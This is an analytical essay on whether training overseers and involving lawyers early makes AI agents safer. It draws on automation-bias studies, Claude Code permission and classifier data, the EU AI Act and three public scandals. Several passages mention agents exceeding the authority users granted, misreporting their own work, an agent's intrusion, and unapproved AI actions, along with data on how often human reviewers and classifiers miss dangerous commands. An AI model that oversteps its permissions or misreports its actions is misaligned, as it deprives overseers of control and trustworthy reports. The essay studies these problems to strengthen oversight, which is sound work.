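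Training can do more for her knowledge. It can teach her which mistakes the agent tends to make and what they look like on her screen. But it can't show her the suppliers the agent dropped before it drew up a shortlist. She will see those only if someone changes the software to display them.

An overseer can also learn to notice when her mind is wandering, but this has limits too. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person would drift off. The Uber operator in Tempe had a similar job.

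A course can explain to the clerk why checking matters, but the way the firm runs her job will probably affect her intentions more. Sterz and colleagues point out that an overseer who has to file a report each time she overrules the system may stop overruling it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research into job design, argues that motivating work makes good intentions more likely, though it can't rule out conflicting interests. The clerk has such a conflict if her supervisor judges her by whether parts arrive on time.

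The conditions may also affect one another. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The finding concerns how people felt, not how well they performed, but it suggests that a firm may waste some of its training if it teaches a clerk to spot bad orders but gives her no way to stop them.

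### How attention fails

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output, or its lack of alerts, despite contrary evidence. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. The clerk makes the first kind of error if she approves the 4,000 fans because the agent recommended them, and the second if she never opens an order because the agent didn't flag it, although the stock file beside her shows that the order is wrong.

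Complacency, the loss of attention that Uber failed to guard against, can last for years without causing an error because it does harm only when the system fails. Approval fatigue comes from the number of requests, so a clerk can develop it even if she thinks the agent is unreliable.

Someone who trusts the agent too much might learn from watching it fail, but someone worn out by requests needs fewer of them or a rest.

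Complacency is particularly hard to train away because it is partly sensible. Sterz and colleagues note that when a system is reliable, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks. If nothing bad follows, they may develop what earlier researchers called "learned carelessness". For example, if 99 of every 100 orders are correct, a clerk who reads them all spends nearly all of that effort confirming what she would have assumed anyway. A colleague who reads none appears to do just as well until an incorrect order arrives.

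A large experiment shows that it can take very little to discourage people from correcting a mistake. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) surveyed crowdworkers about their attitudes to AI, and a week later invited them to do a seemingly unrelated task. The 2,784 people who completed it were each shown ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. For each table, they had to say whether a figure supposedly extracted by an AI was correct. The researchers had planted four types of error in the figures, modelled on mistakes that language models make.

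The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that participants were less likely to correct the wrong figures when correcting them took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably. The oven-maker could act on the finding about effort without training anyone. If approving an order takes one click and rejecting it takes a six-box form, the firm can shorten the form. The finding about attitudes is harder to use, since people who like AI may differ from sceptics in other ways, such as how carefully they read tables. Crowdworkers also have less to lose from a wrong emissions figure than a clerk has from a wrong order.

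Experts make such errors as well. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. In 67 of the 560 assessments made with AI, the experts moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to agree with it. They corrected a mistake of their own in 29 of these cases and abandoned a right answer in the other 38, or about 7% of all assessments made with AI.

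That 7% probably understates the danger. The 560 assessments seem to include those in which the AI was right or already agreed with the expert, so among experts who started with the right answer and then received wrong advice, more than 7% must have switched. Time pressure left the rate about the same but seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The researchers had too little data for formal tests, so this is only a pattern in the averages.

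No single rate of automation bias will apply to purchasing. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed 37 evaluations of AI that helps people analyse data. Even among studies where the AI suggested one answer for the person to accept or reject, results conflicted on whether domain experts showed automation bias. Ziadeh and Knoche attribute some of the contradictions to vague task descriptions and too little testing with the system's intended users.

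### Practice with failures

If staff have never seen an agent fail, the obvious remedy is to show them failures during training. *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) tested this with 24 participants, who ran a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. All of them could check the aid's diagnoses against readings from the system. During training, the aid gave wrong diagnoses to some participants but not to others. Later, it gave everyone a wrong diagnosis.

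The researchers measured complacency directly by recording how much of the relevant information each participant looked at before accepting a diagnosis. Participants who had encountered failures in training looked at more of it, but this training did not reliably stop them from following a wrong diagnosis.

The experiment was too small to establish whether the practice made people less likely to follow wrong advice. Each group had about a dozen people. If five untrained people had followed the wrong diagnosis, the difference would have passed the usual test of statistical significance only if nobody in the trained group had done so. Training that halved these errors would be well worth having, but an experiment of this size would almost certainly have failed to detect the effect. The result on checking is more reliable because the researchers could measure it many times for each person.

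Some newer evidence about agents comes from people's judgements rather than their performance. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and identified 23 kinds of failure, such as exceeding the authority the user had granted and misreporting what the agent had done. They then showed scenarios of these failures to 73 experienced users. People who had met a failure before rated it as easier to notice than did people who thought it plausible but had never met it. This could be because practice with failures helps people notice them, or because people who are good at noticing failures report having met more of them.

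The same users thought that the more severe failures were harder to notice. If they are right, the clerk's everyday experience will prepare her for the wrong failures. She will see plenty of late deliveries and the odd wrong gasket, but perhaps never a changed bank account, so the firm would have to simulate one. The firm also can't just ask staff which failures they remember, because Mittal and colleagues found that people failed to recall many kinds unprompted but recognised them once they saw a scenario.

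This suggests that a training exercise should start from the agent's permissions. For each action the agent can take, somebody would describe a harmful version and show the clerk an example. The list will still be incomplete, and an overseer who has practised on ten known failures may become complacent because she thinks she knows every way the agent can fail.

### General courses about AI

Many firms prefer to teach staff about AI in general. One experiment suggests that this can make matters worse. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 758 consultants at BCG to work without AI, with GPT-4 (then OpenAI's most capable model), or with GPT-4 and a short training overview on how to use it. BCG took part in the research and advises clients on AI.

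On tasks that suited the model, both groups with AI did much better than the group without. But the researchers designed another task to be beyond the model's abilities. Consultants had to combine a spreadsheet with interview notes to advise a company on its brands, and the notes contained details that changed the answer. About 84% of the consultants without AI got it right, compared with about 70% of those with GPT-4 alone and 60% of those who also had the overview.

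The overview taught people how to prompt the model but not how to catch its mistakes. It may have made them more inclined to rely on the model, or better at getting a persuasive wrong answer from it. The experiment was not designed to separate these effects. It is also old, and today's models would probably do the task easily, so its results no longer apply to them. But a firm can still make the same mistake with tasks that are too hard for its current agent. A vendor's introductory session for the purchasing agent would very likely cover how to get the most from it, and the oven-maker might record that session as oversight training.

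A course that encourages suspicion would instead risk making staff reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with members of the general public. Participants made an identification, saw advice from an AI, and could then change their answer. The cadets switched from a correct answer to follow wrong advice in 3.9% of cases, compared with 9.0% for the public, but they were no more likely to accept correct advice. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

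The study did not randomly assign people to West Point, and cadets differ from the public in age, selection and much else, so the gap may have nothing to do with training. But it shows why a test of overseers must count both bad orders approved and good orders rejected. A clerk who rejects every unusual order will catch all the bad ones but will also block good ones that the factory needs to keep running.

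Mitchell and colleagues propose a more specific course than either of these, which they call critical evaluation training. It would teach overseers which errors to expect, how to tell a fluent output from a correct one, and which outputs deserve the most scrutiny. The proposal is sensible and draws on earlier research, but they did not test it on people overseeing agents.

### What experience teaches users of a coding agent

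Most of the data about people overseeing real agents comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default required the user's permission before it ran commands or changed files. Users could approve each action, turn on automatic approval, or interrupt the agent while it worked.

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and its next stop), compared with about 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

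Anthropic infers that experienced users still oversee agents, but have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports the same figures under the heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit, since the intervention rate nearly doubled but rose by only four percentage points.

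The reasons for interrupting only weakly support the idea that people learn to catch dangerous actions. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Part of the rise in interruptions may also come from users turning on automatic approval. A user who approves every step can object by refusing permission, but under automatic approval she can object only by interrupting.

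People who were bad at supervising the agent may also have stopped using it, which would make the experienced group look skilled even if nobody had learned anything. The number of interventions is an ambiguous measure too. Among Anthropic's own employees, the average fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Interventions may have fallen because the agent needed less help, because staff were paying less attention, or both.

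### One dangerous command in a long session

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests for permission. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many are clicking by reflex, but attentive users would also approve nearly all the requests if nearly all were harmless. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that they can be critical when they want to be. That comparison isn't quite fair, because people can dislike a plan for many reasons unrelated to danger.

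A quarter of interactive agent sessions start in a mode that skips all permission requests, and 62% of users have at some point either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about a type of system command. A firm might therefore believe that a person reviews every command when that person has already turned off the requests.

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it hired 1,053 testers, through a research company, to do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The command could not run, even if the tester approved it. Testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured.

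Testers stopped the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6%. A classifier, an AI model that Anthropic uses to approve or block an agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. A firm that used both would therefore have stopped 943 commands and missed 110.

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. If approving orders is like approving commands, the clerk could also be catching fewer bad orders by the end of her batch of sixty.

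Anthropic has a clear commercial interest in this result. It published the figures when it announced that the classifier would replace manual approval as the standard setting for most individual and team subscriptions. An agent that works for hours without stopping to ask is more useful and probably gets more use, and Anthropic advertises that business customers who let the classifier decide complete about 25% more code changes. The experiment also leaves out several things that matter to a firm choosing between software and trained people:

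- The testers were working on somebody else's code in a test environment, so they had little reason to worry about damage. An engineer might read a command more carefully if it could delete her own work.
- Anthropic doesn't say how often testers or the classifier blocked harmless commands in the experiment. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier evaluation on employees' ordinary work, in which the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions.
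- The dangerous commands were clearly dangerous. In that earlier evaluation, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. It usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.
- Nobody trained the testers to look for dangerous commands, and there was no comparison group that had such training.

The experiment gives a baseline for training to improve on, but it doesn't show that training would fail. Some of the 52 real actions are in Anthropic's collection because an employee refused permission, so people do catch some such actions in their own work. Anthropic wrote that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

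Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that the classifier is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He also notes that it would still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. The drop from 17% to 5% may be the most useful number for the oven-maker, because it suggests a remedy that doesn't need a course. The clerk could review twenty orders at a time and do something else in between. This might not help, though, because Anthropic doesn't say whether the research company timed the dangerous request at random. Testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

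### Knowing the work itself

The clerk's main advantage may be that she knows purchasing. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. For the analysis, Claude rated how expert each user seemed at the task in hand, rather than at programming in general. An accountant who had never programmed in Python could count as an expert if she knew which rules a Python script had to follow and caught the month-end case it got wrong.

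Among sessions that ran into trouble, such as errors, failed tests or a frustrated user, 4% of novices' and 15% of experts' still ended in success with hard evidence, such as code that passed its tests. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Most of the benefit came from moving from novice to intermediate. This is encouraging for a firm training the clerk's successor, who may need a working knowledge of purchasing rather than twenty years of experience.

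Anthropic compared sessions that were similar in kind of work, value and subject, but it couldn't randomly assign expertise. The measure of expertise is also partly circular. Claude rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so a session that is going well may make its user look more expert. The study also measured whether people got what they wanted, not whether they stopped something harmful. Someone who is very good at getting an agent to finish the job could also be quick to approve a risky shortcut.

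Expertise is also limited to its field. The clerk who knows gaskets well may be no better than anyone else at judging a payment file. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced people relied too much on AI just outside their own field, for instance when a developer used an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. Developers also treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

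Trained staff may also lose their skills. Bainbridge predicted in 1983 that this would happen to operators who only watched automated systems, and there is some recent evidence of it among doctors. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards.

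The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so a change in patients or workload may explain some of the fall. If the cause was loss of skill, experienced doctors lost it within months, which is faster than many firms would expect. If the same happened to the clerk, she would be losing her feel for prices and suppliers just as the agent's good record was making her more relaxed about it.

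The clerk could place some orders by hand each week to maintain her skill, which would also give her successor a way to learn. Mitchell and colleagues worry that people who start with agents may never acquire the skill. But evidence that AI erodes a skill doesn't show that a few hours of practice preserves it, or that a clerk who has kept her skill will use it late in the day. The decline over long sessions gives some indirect support for rotating staff, but rotation could also move people to work they know less well.

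### A trial of four kinds of training

On this evidence, the oven-maker should spend most of its training time on examples of the agent failing. Only this kind of training has direct experimental support here, and the experiment found that it led to more checking, not fewer wrong decisions. The next priority is some regular purchasing by hand, because knowledge of the work is associated with better results and seems to fade. Rotation is easy enough to try. A general course on AI has the weakest support as preparation for oversight, though it may be useful for other reasons.

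A proper trial could overturn that order. It would need one or more large companies with many people doing similar oversight work. The researchers would randomly assign overseers to a general course on AI, practice with the agent's failures, regular work without the agent, rotation between tasks, or no extra preparation. Everyone would then oversee the agent as usual for six months, because a test the day after a course would measure people at their most alert rather than during routine work months later.

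During those months, the researchers would plant errors and stop any that overseers approved from doing harm. The errors would include both wrong recommendations and problems that the agent failed to flag, since training may reduce one kind and not the other. Some would resemble the examples from training and others would be new, and they would appear both early and late in a shift. The researchers would also plant orders that looked odd but were correct, to find out whether trained overseers had become better at telling good orders from bad or just more likely to reject orders. All five groups would have to know equally well that errors might be planted, because the knowledge itself may keep people alert.

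The size of the trial matters as much as its design. Suppose untrained overseers caught 14% of planted errors, roughly the rate in Anthropic's experiment. If each overseer faced one planted error, the trial would need about 130 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 28%. To have the same chance of detecting a rise to 20%, it would need about 600 in each. Planting several errors per person would reduce these numbers, but planting too many would make errors seem common and spoil the test of complacency.

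Firms could collect weaker evidence in the meantime. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether overseers spend less time on each review while approving as much as before, and whether they disagree with the agent less often as a shift goes on. Firms could also give overseers a break or more training when they miss a planted error. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the data to judge people's performance. Overseers who know that their reviews are timed can also distort the data by leaving each item open longer without checking it.

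A full trial would also test Green's doubts about whether training can keep an overseer competent. If training helped in the first week but not after six months, a single course would not be enough. Even if training doubled the share of planted errors caught from 14% to 28%, and the gain lasted, the overseer would still approve 72% of them. That might be tolerable for orders of standard screws, but not for changes to suppliers' bank details.

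## Does bringing in lawyers early prevent harm?

A lawyer who joins the project before launch can ask why the purchasing agent needs permission to change suppliers' bank details. If nobody has a good answer, the IT department can remove the permission before a fraudster uses it to steal money. The clerk would still have to read her sixty orders herself.

This usual argument for involving lawyers early is plausible, but it depends on somebody acting on the lawyer's advice and on the lawyer being willing to give unwelcome advice. Three public scandals over automated systems suggest that neither is safe to assume.

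### What a firm settles before launch

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Rejecting a job applicant probably has such an effect, but buying gaskets does not. If the oven-maker learned this only after an agent had rejected 900 applicants, it might have to reconsider all of them, whereas if it had known beforehand, it could have given the agent a smaller job.

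The firm should expect to be held responsible for what its agent promises. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected what it took to be the airline's argument, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The damages were only about C$650, but a purchasing agent can commit a firm to far more. Before launch, the oven-maker's lawyer could write to suppliers that orders above a certain amount need a manager's signature. Sending that letter after the agent has bought a year's supply of the wrong heating element won't cancel the order.

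The firm also has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract with the agent's vendor. At that point it can ask the vendor to share losses and to give notice before changing the underlying model. The vendor has much less reason to agree once the firm depends on its product.

Records are the hardest thing to add later, since nobody can go back and log what the agent did last March. If the agent uses the clerk's login, the firm may not be able to show whether the agent or the clerk changed a supplier's account number.

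The lawyer can also find out in advance who must be told about a failure and how soon. Under the GDPR, for instance, an organisation normally has 72 hours to notify the regulator after learning of a personal data breach. OpenAI's staff had treated its agent's intrusion as a technical matter, and the company took 29 days to tell Services Australia. A lawyer might have seen sooner that a government would care, but might also have advised the company to say nothing until it was sure of the facts.

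### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, turns some of these choices into legal duties. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act and postponed its main duties for "high-risk" systems. The table below follows the amended text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

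| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Every provider and deployer of AI | Take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who use it | Since February 2025; weaker wording since July 2026 |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
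| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | The same two dates |
| 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance | Assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use | 2 December 2027 |

Article 26 matters most to a deployer. The deployer must keep the system logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. After a serious incident, such as a death or serious damage to property, it must immediately inform the provider first, then the distributor or importer and the authorities. An employer must also tell affected workers and their representatives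 before it starts using a high-risk system at work.

These duties cover much of what a lawyer brought in early would raise. Article 26 requires overseers to have authority as well as training, so a firm that names the clerk as overseer but lets only IT staff stop the agent would have trouble complying.

Article 4 of the EU AI Act used to require companies to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. It now requires them only to support the development of AI literacy, and the EU has added that they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. The EU says it made the change because the old duty burdened companies, particularly small ones. A general introductory course would probably be enough to comply, although such courses have the weakest evidence behind them as preparation for overseeing an agent.

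The new dates also create an awkward incentive to launch early. The Act will cover a high-risk system already in use on the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private firm that launches a hiring agent in November 2027 could therefore avoid duties that a competitor launching the following January would have. Vendors update agents often, so how long the firm avoids those duties may depend on how its lawyers, and eventually the courts, interpret "significant".

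The purchasing agent may not come under Articles 14 and 26. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents count as AI systems under the AI Act, but are high-risk only if they are part of certain regulated products or intended for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. The list covers hiring but not buying steel. A lawyer who checked only the AI Act could therefore tell the oven-maker that the agent needs no trained overseer, even though it can redirect every payment the firm makes.

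Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after launch. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. A lawyer who reviewed only the results from Anthropic's offices would have had little reason to ask about these problems. Lawyers therefore need to repeat their early review when the agent moves to new work or gains a new permission.

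### Singapore's advice to deployers

Singapore has voluntary guidance written specifically for AI agents. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, developed by the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), appeared on 22 January 2026. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind for enterprises.

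The framework recommends that a firm choose suitable tasks and limit an agent's autonomy and access before launch, decide when a person must approve an action, test and control the agent throughout its use, and inform and train its users. MDDI gives making a payment as an example of an action that creates new risks, so the purchasing agent, which the EU's high-risk rules probably don't cover, is close to the kind of system the framework is meant for.

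CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, a law firm's summary, says organisations should write down who is responsible for what and clarify how they share risks and obligations with outside parties such as model developers. Some of this is legal work. Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* lists the internal roles as decision makers, product teams and cybersecurity teams. A firm could divide the work among these three groups without consulting a lawyer until the contract was ready to sign.

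The framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A careful firm therefore has some reason to follow it anyway, though a careless one can adopt its vocabulary without following it. It is too early to know which has been more common.

### Robodebt: early advice that officials did not follow

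Government lawyers gave the right advice before Australia's Robodebt scheme began. From 2015 to 2019, the government used an automated method to look for people it had overpaid in welfare benefits. The method took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. Benefits they had properly claimed while out of work would look like a debt, and they would have to prove they didn't owe it.

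In December 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the law. According to the royal commission that reported in July 2023, a briefing to the minister in early 2015 said that the law might have to change. The proposal that later went to cabinet said that no new legislation was needed, although the method was essentially the same. The commission criticised the minister, Scott Morrison, for not finding out why the advice had apparently changed. He rejects its findings against him.

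Further warnings did not stop it. In 2017, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals decided that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government did not lodge an appeal, which would have risked a more public ruling, and it kept using the method. In 2018, an outside law firm also concluded that the method was unlawful, but the department left the advice in draft. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case. A judge later found that it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

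The lawyers gave their advice about as early as they could have, but they had no way to make officials act on it. The officials who received it wanted the scheme and could leave the advice out of the next document. Something similar could happen at the oven-maker if the lawyer writes that the agent must not be able to change bank details, but the project team's approval form records only that the team consulted him.

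### A Dutch memo that managers set aside

In the Netherlands, an internal lawyer gave advice after the harm had begun, but in time to shorten it. In 2014, the tax authority suspected fraud and stopped paying childcare benefits to several hundred families who used the same childminding agency. In March 2017, after the country's highest administrative court ruled for one of the parents, a legal adviser at the authority, Sandra Palmen, wrote that it had acted wrongly and should compensate the families.

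Managers set her memo aside and, by her account, stopped involving her in the matter. The families began receiving compensation only in late 2019, and the memo became public only in 2020. That December, a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), a report on a much larger group of parents whom the state had treated as fraudsters, often because of small mistakes in their paperwork. The committee blamed parliament and the courts as well as ministers and officials. The government resigned the following month.

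The tax authority also used a risk model that learned from past cases to choose which benefit claims to check. The privacy regulator later fined the authority over its use of nationality. Palmen's memo was about how officials had treated the families, which a lawyer could judge without understanding the model. Her case suggests that a written warning is not enough if only the people it criticises read it.

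### Lawyers who defended a faulty system

Lawyers at the British Post Office had influence, but this did not prevent harm. The Post Office prosecuted people itself, so its lawyers helped decide whom to charge and what evidence to disclose. Its accounting system, Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied, sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office held the sub-postmasters who ran its branches liable for these shortfalls. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 of them on evidence from Horizon, including about 700 in cases the Post Office brought.

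In July 2013, Simon Clarke, a barrister at a law firm that worked for the Post Office, advised the Post Office that its main expert witness, a Fujitsu engineer, had not told the courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office stopped using him and brought very few such prosecutions afterwards, so the advice probably prevented some harm. But the Post Office did not tell most of the people already convicted about the problem. It had the same law firm review their cases, although the firm had conducted some of the prosecutions.

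The Post Office's lawyers then defended Horizon against a civil claim by 555 people, most of them sub-postmasters. After losing the first main judgment in 2019, the Post Office asked the judge to step aside, alleging bias. He refused, and later that year found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls. In 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It called the prosecutions "an affront to the conscience of the court" because of the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose.

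The Post Office's contract with Fujitsu made matters worse because it covered only a limited number of requests for detailed audit data each year. Further requests cost extra, so the Post Office had a financial reason not to fetch records that might have cleared a defendant. A lawyer who had asked for unlimited access before the contract was signed might have done more good than any lawyer who later argued about the evidence.

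Clarke found the problem, so lawyers were capable of seeing it. But most of the Post Office's lawyers were there to help it win, and lawyers in that role are badly placed to decide whether their client's software works.

The same conflict affects how firms learn from failures. Communications with lawyers are often confidential, and firms use this to protect themselves in court. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with data breaches for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often discouraged investigators from writing a full report or recommending improvements, in case the firm later had to give the document to an opponent. Kroll and colleagues list routing communications through lawyers in this way as a sign that a company suppresses bad news. The oven-maker could reduce the risk by having engineers report an agent's faults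 directly to whoever can stop it, with a copy to the lawyer.

### What carries over to AI agents

None of these systems was an AI agent. Robodebt applied one formula, which a lawyer could compare with the statute without seeing the software. Lawyers can't check an agent's actions this way, because its next action may depend on an email that nobody has sent yet. They can still review what the agent has permission to do, which is probably more useful for the oven-maker.

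The three organisations also had unusual power over the people they harmed. They could demand repayment or prosecute, and a benefit claimant can't move to another tax authority. The oven-maker's suppliers can refuse to deal with its agent, so some mistakes will be noticed sooner, but the company's employees and job applicants have less choice.

The way the warnings failed applies more readily to AI agents, because it had little to do with software. Officials left advice out of a proposal, managers ignored a memo, and lawyers put defending a case ahead of finding out what had gone wrong. The same could happen at any firm that uses an AI agent. These cases can't show how often it happens, however, because inquiries investigate disasters.

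### When compliance is only symbolic

Studies of ordinary companies provide fuller evidence, though most concern older laws. For *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed corporate privacy officers and others in the United States and four European countries. They found the strongest practices in the United States and Germany. Leading companies there had senior privacy officers with access to top management, and they placed trained staff inside business units who could influence products during design.

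This is the most direct support for early involvement, though it concerns early involvement combined with authority. But Bamberger and Mulligan chose companies with a reputation for handling privacy well, and relied largely on what the people in charge of privacy told them. They did not measure whether customers suffered fewer harms.

For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), the legal scholar Ari Waldman interviewed people lower down in technology companies. He reports that engineers and product managers often thought of privacy narrowly, as security or giving users notice, and that lawyers had little part in design. A privacy officer may sincerely believe that her staff shape the product, while an engineer remembers one meeting about the wording of a policy. Similarly, the oven-maker's lawyer might say that he reviewed the agent even though the clerk has never heard of him.

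Waldman draws on the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who studied how American employers responded to laws against discrimination. The laws were vague about what employers had to do, so many wrote policies and set up complaints offices, some of which changed little. Policies and reviews that show obedience to a rule without changing what people do are called symbolic compliance. Edelman and her colleagues examined 1,024 federal court decisions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly treated such policies and offices as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked.

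Lawyers may therefore have a good professional reason to recommend measures that would impress a court but do little for safety. The same could happen with the AI Act. The oven-maker could send the clerk on a course, name her as overseer of a hiring agent and keep every log for six months without anyone reading them. These steps might satisfy a judge, but they wouldn't stop the agent from rejecting the wrong applicants.

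Symbolic measures can still be useful. An unread log becomes useful when somebody has a reason to read it, and an employee can point to a policy when her manager ignores it. A director could check whether a legal review had any effect by comparing the agent's permissions before and after it. If no permissions changed across twenty projects, either the teams had designed all twenty very well or the reviews were only symbolic.

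### The complaint that legal review only delays

People who want to deploy agents sooner can cite a 2026 survey by OneTrust, which sells governance software. Help Net Security reports that 96% of respondents said governance, risk or review requirements had slowed, paused or complicated at least one AI project. Projects that used agents were affected most often.

Nearly half of the respondents also reported at least one incident in the past year in which AI took actions that nobody had approved. This may mean that reviewers are right to slow agents down, since AI so often exceeds its authority, or that their reviews cause delays without preventing such actions. The published figures don't show whether the AI involved had been reviewed, so they can't be used to tell which is true. OneTrust also benefits from both findings, because it sells software to firms that want faster reviews and better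 control.

Survey respondents most often blamed the delays on problems with data quality, access, privacy and security, and some mentioned unclear ownership or inconsistent manual reviews. They didn't single out lawyers as the cause. A lawyer who joins early might save time on these problems, for example by settling who owns the project before departments start to disagree about it.

Delay can nonetheless make an organisation less safe. A third of respondents said that employees had used unapproved AI tools because approved ones were not available quickly enough. If the oven-maker's lawyer takes three months over every request, the sales team may connect an agent to the customer database without his review. Malik's figures from Microsoft suggest that delay can also harm customers by letting faults last for hours.

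The complaint is therefore justified for some reviews. An agent that buys standard screws under a daily cap hardly needs a lawyer each time, so he could approve the limits once and let any project within them proceed. He would individually review agents that can move money, change bank details or make decisions about people. A deadline for his answer would also help, provided that only the restricted version can go ahead if he misses it.

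Robodebt shows that the delay caused by legal advice can also be a benefit. If officials had followed the 2014 advice, they would have had to change the law or drop the method. Either would have taken longer than going ahead but cost far less.

### Timing, authority or independence?

Authority seems to matter most in these cases. Robodebt had early legal advice that lacked authority, and the Dutch memo would have helped even after three years if managers had acted on it. Advice can do more good when it comes early, because removing a permission before launch takes almost no effort. Independence matters most when the organisation already has something to defend, which explains much of what went wrong at the Post Office. Three cases can't firmly establish this order of importance, but they suggest that inviting a lawyer to the first meeting is not enough.

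Giving lawyers a veto over every agent would go too far, because they may know little about how the agent works and lose nothing by refusing. Judges in American administrative law face a similar problem. As Caputo explains in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025), they often lack the expertise to say whether a government agency made the right decision, but they can still check that the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons rather than a justification it thought of later.

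A firm could adopt a similar rule. If the operations director wanted to launch against the lawyer's advice, she would have to write down her reasons, and somebody outside the project, such as the board's audit committee, would read the advice and the reasons before the launch. Under such a rule, an official in Canberra would have had to explain in writing why Robodebt no longer needed legislation, and although the official could have done so dishonestly, that would have been harder than saying nothing.

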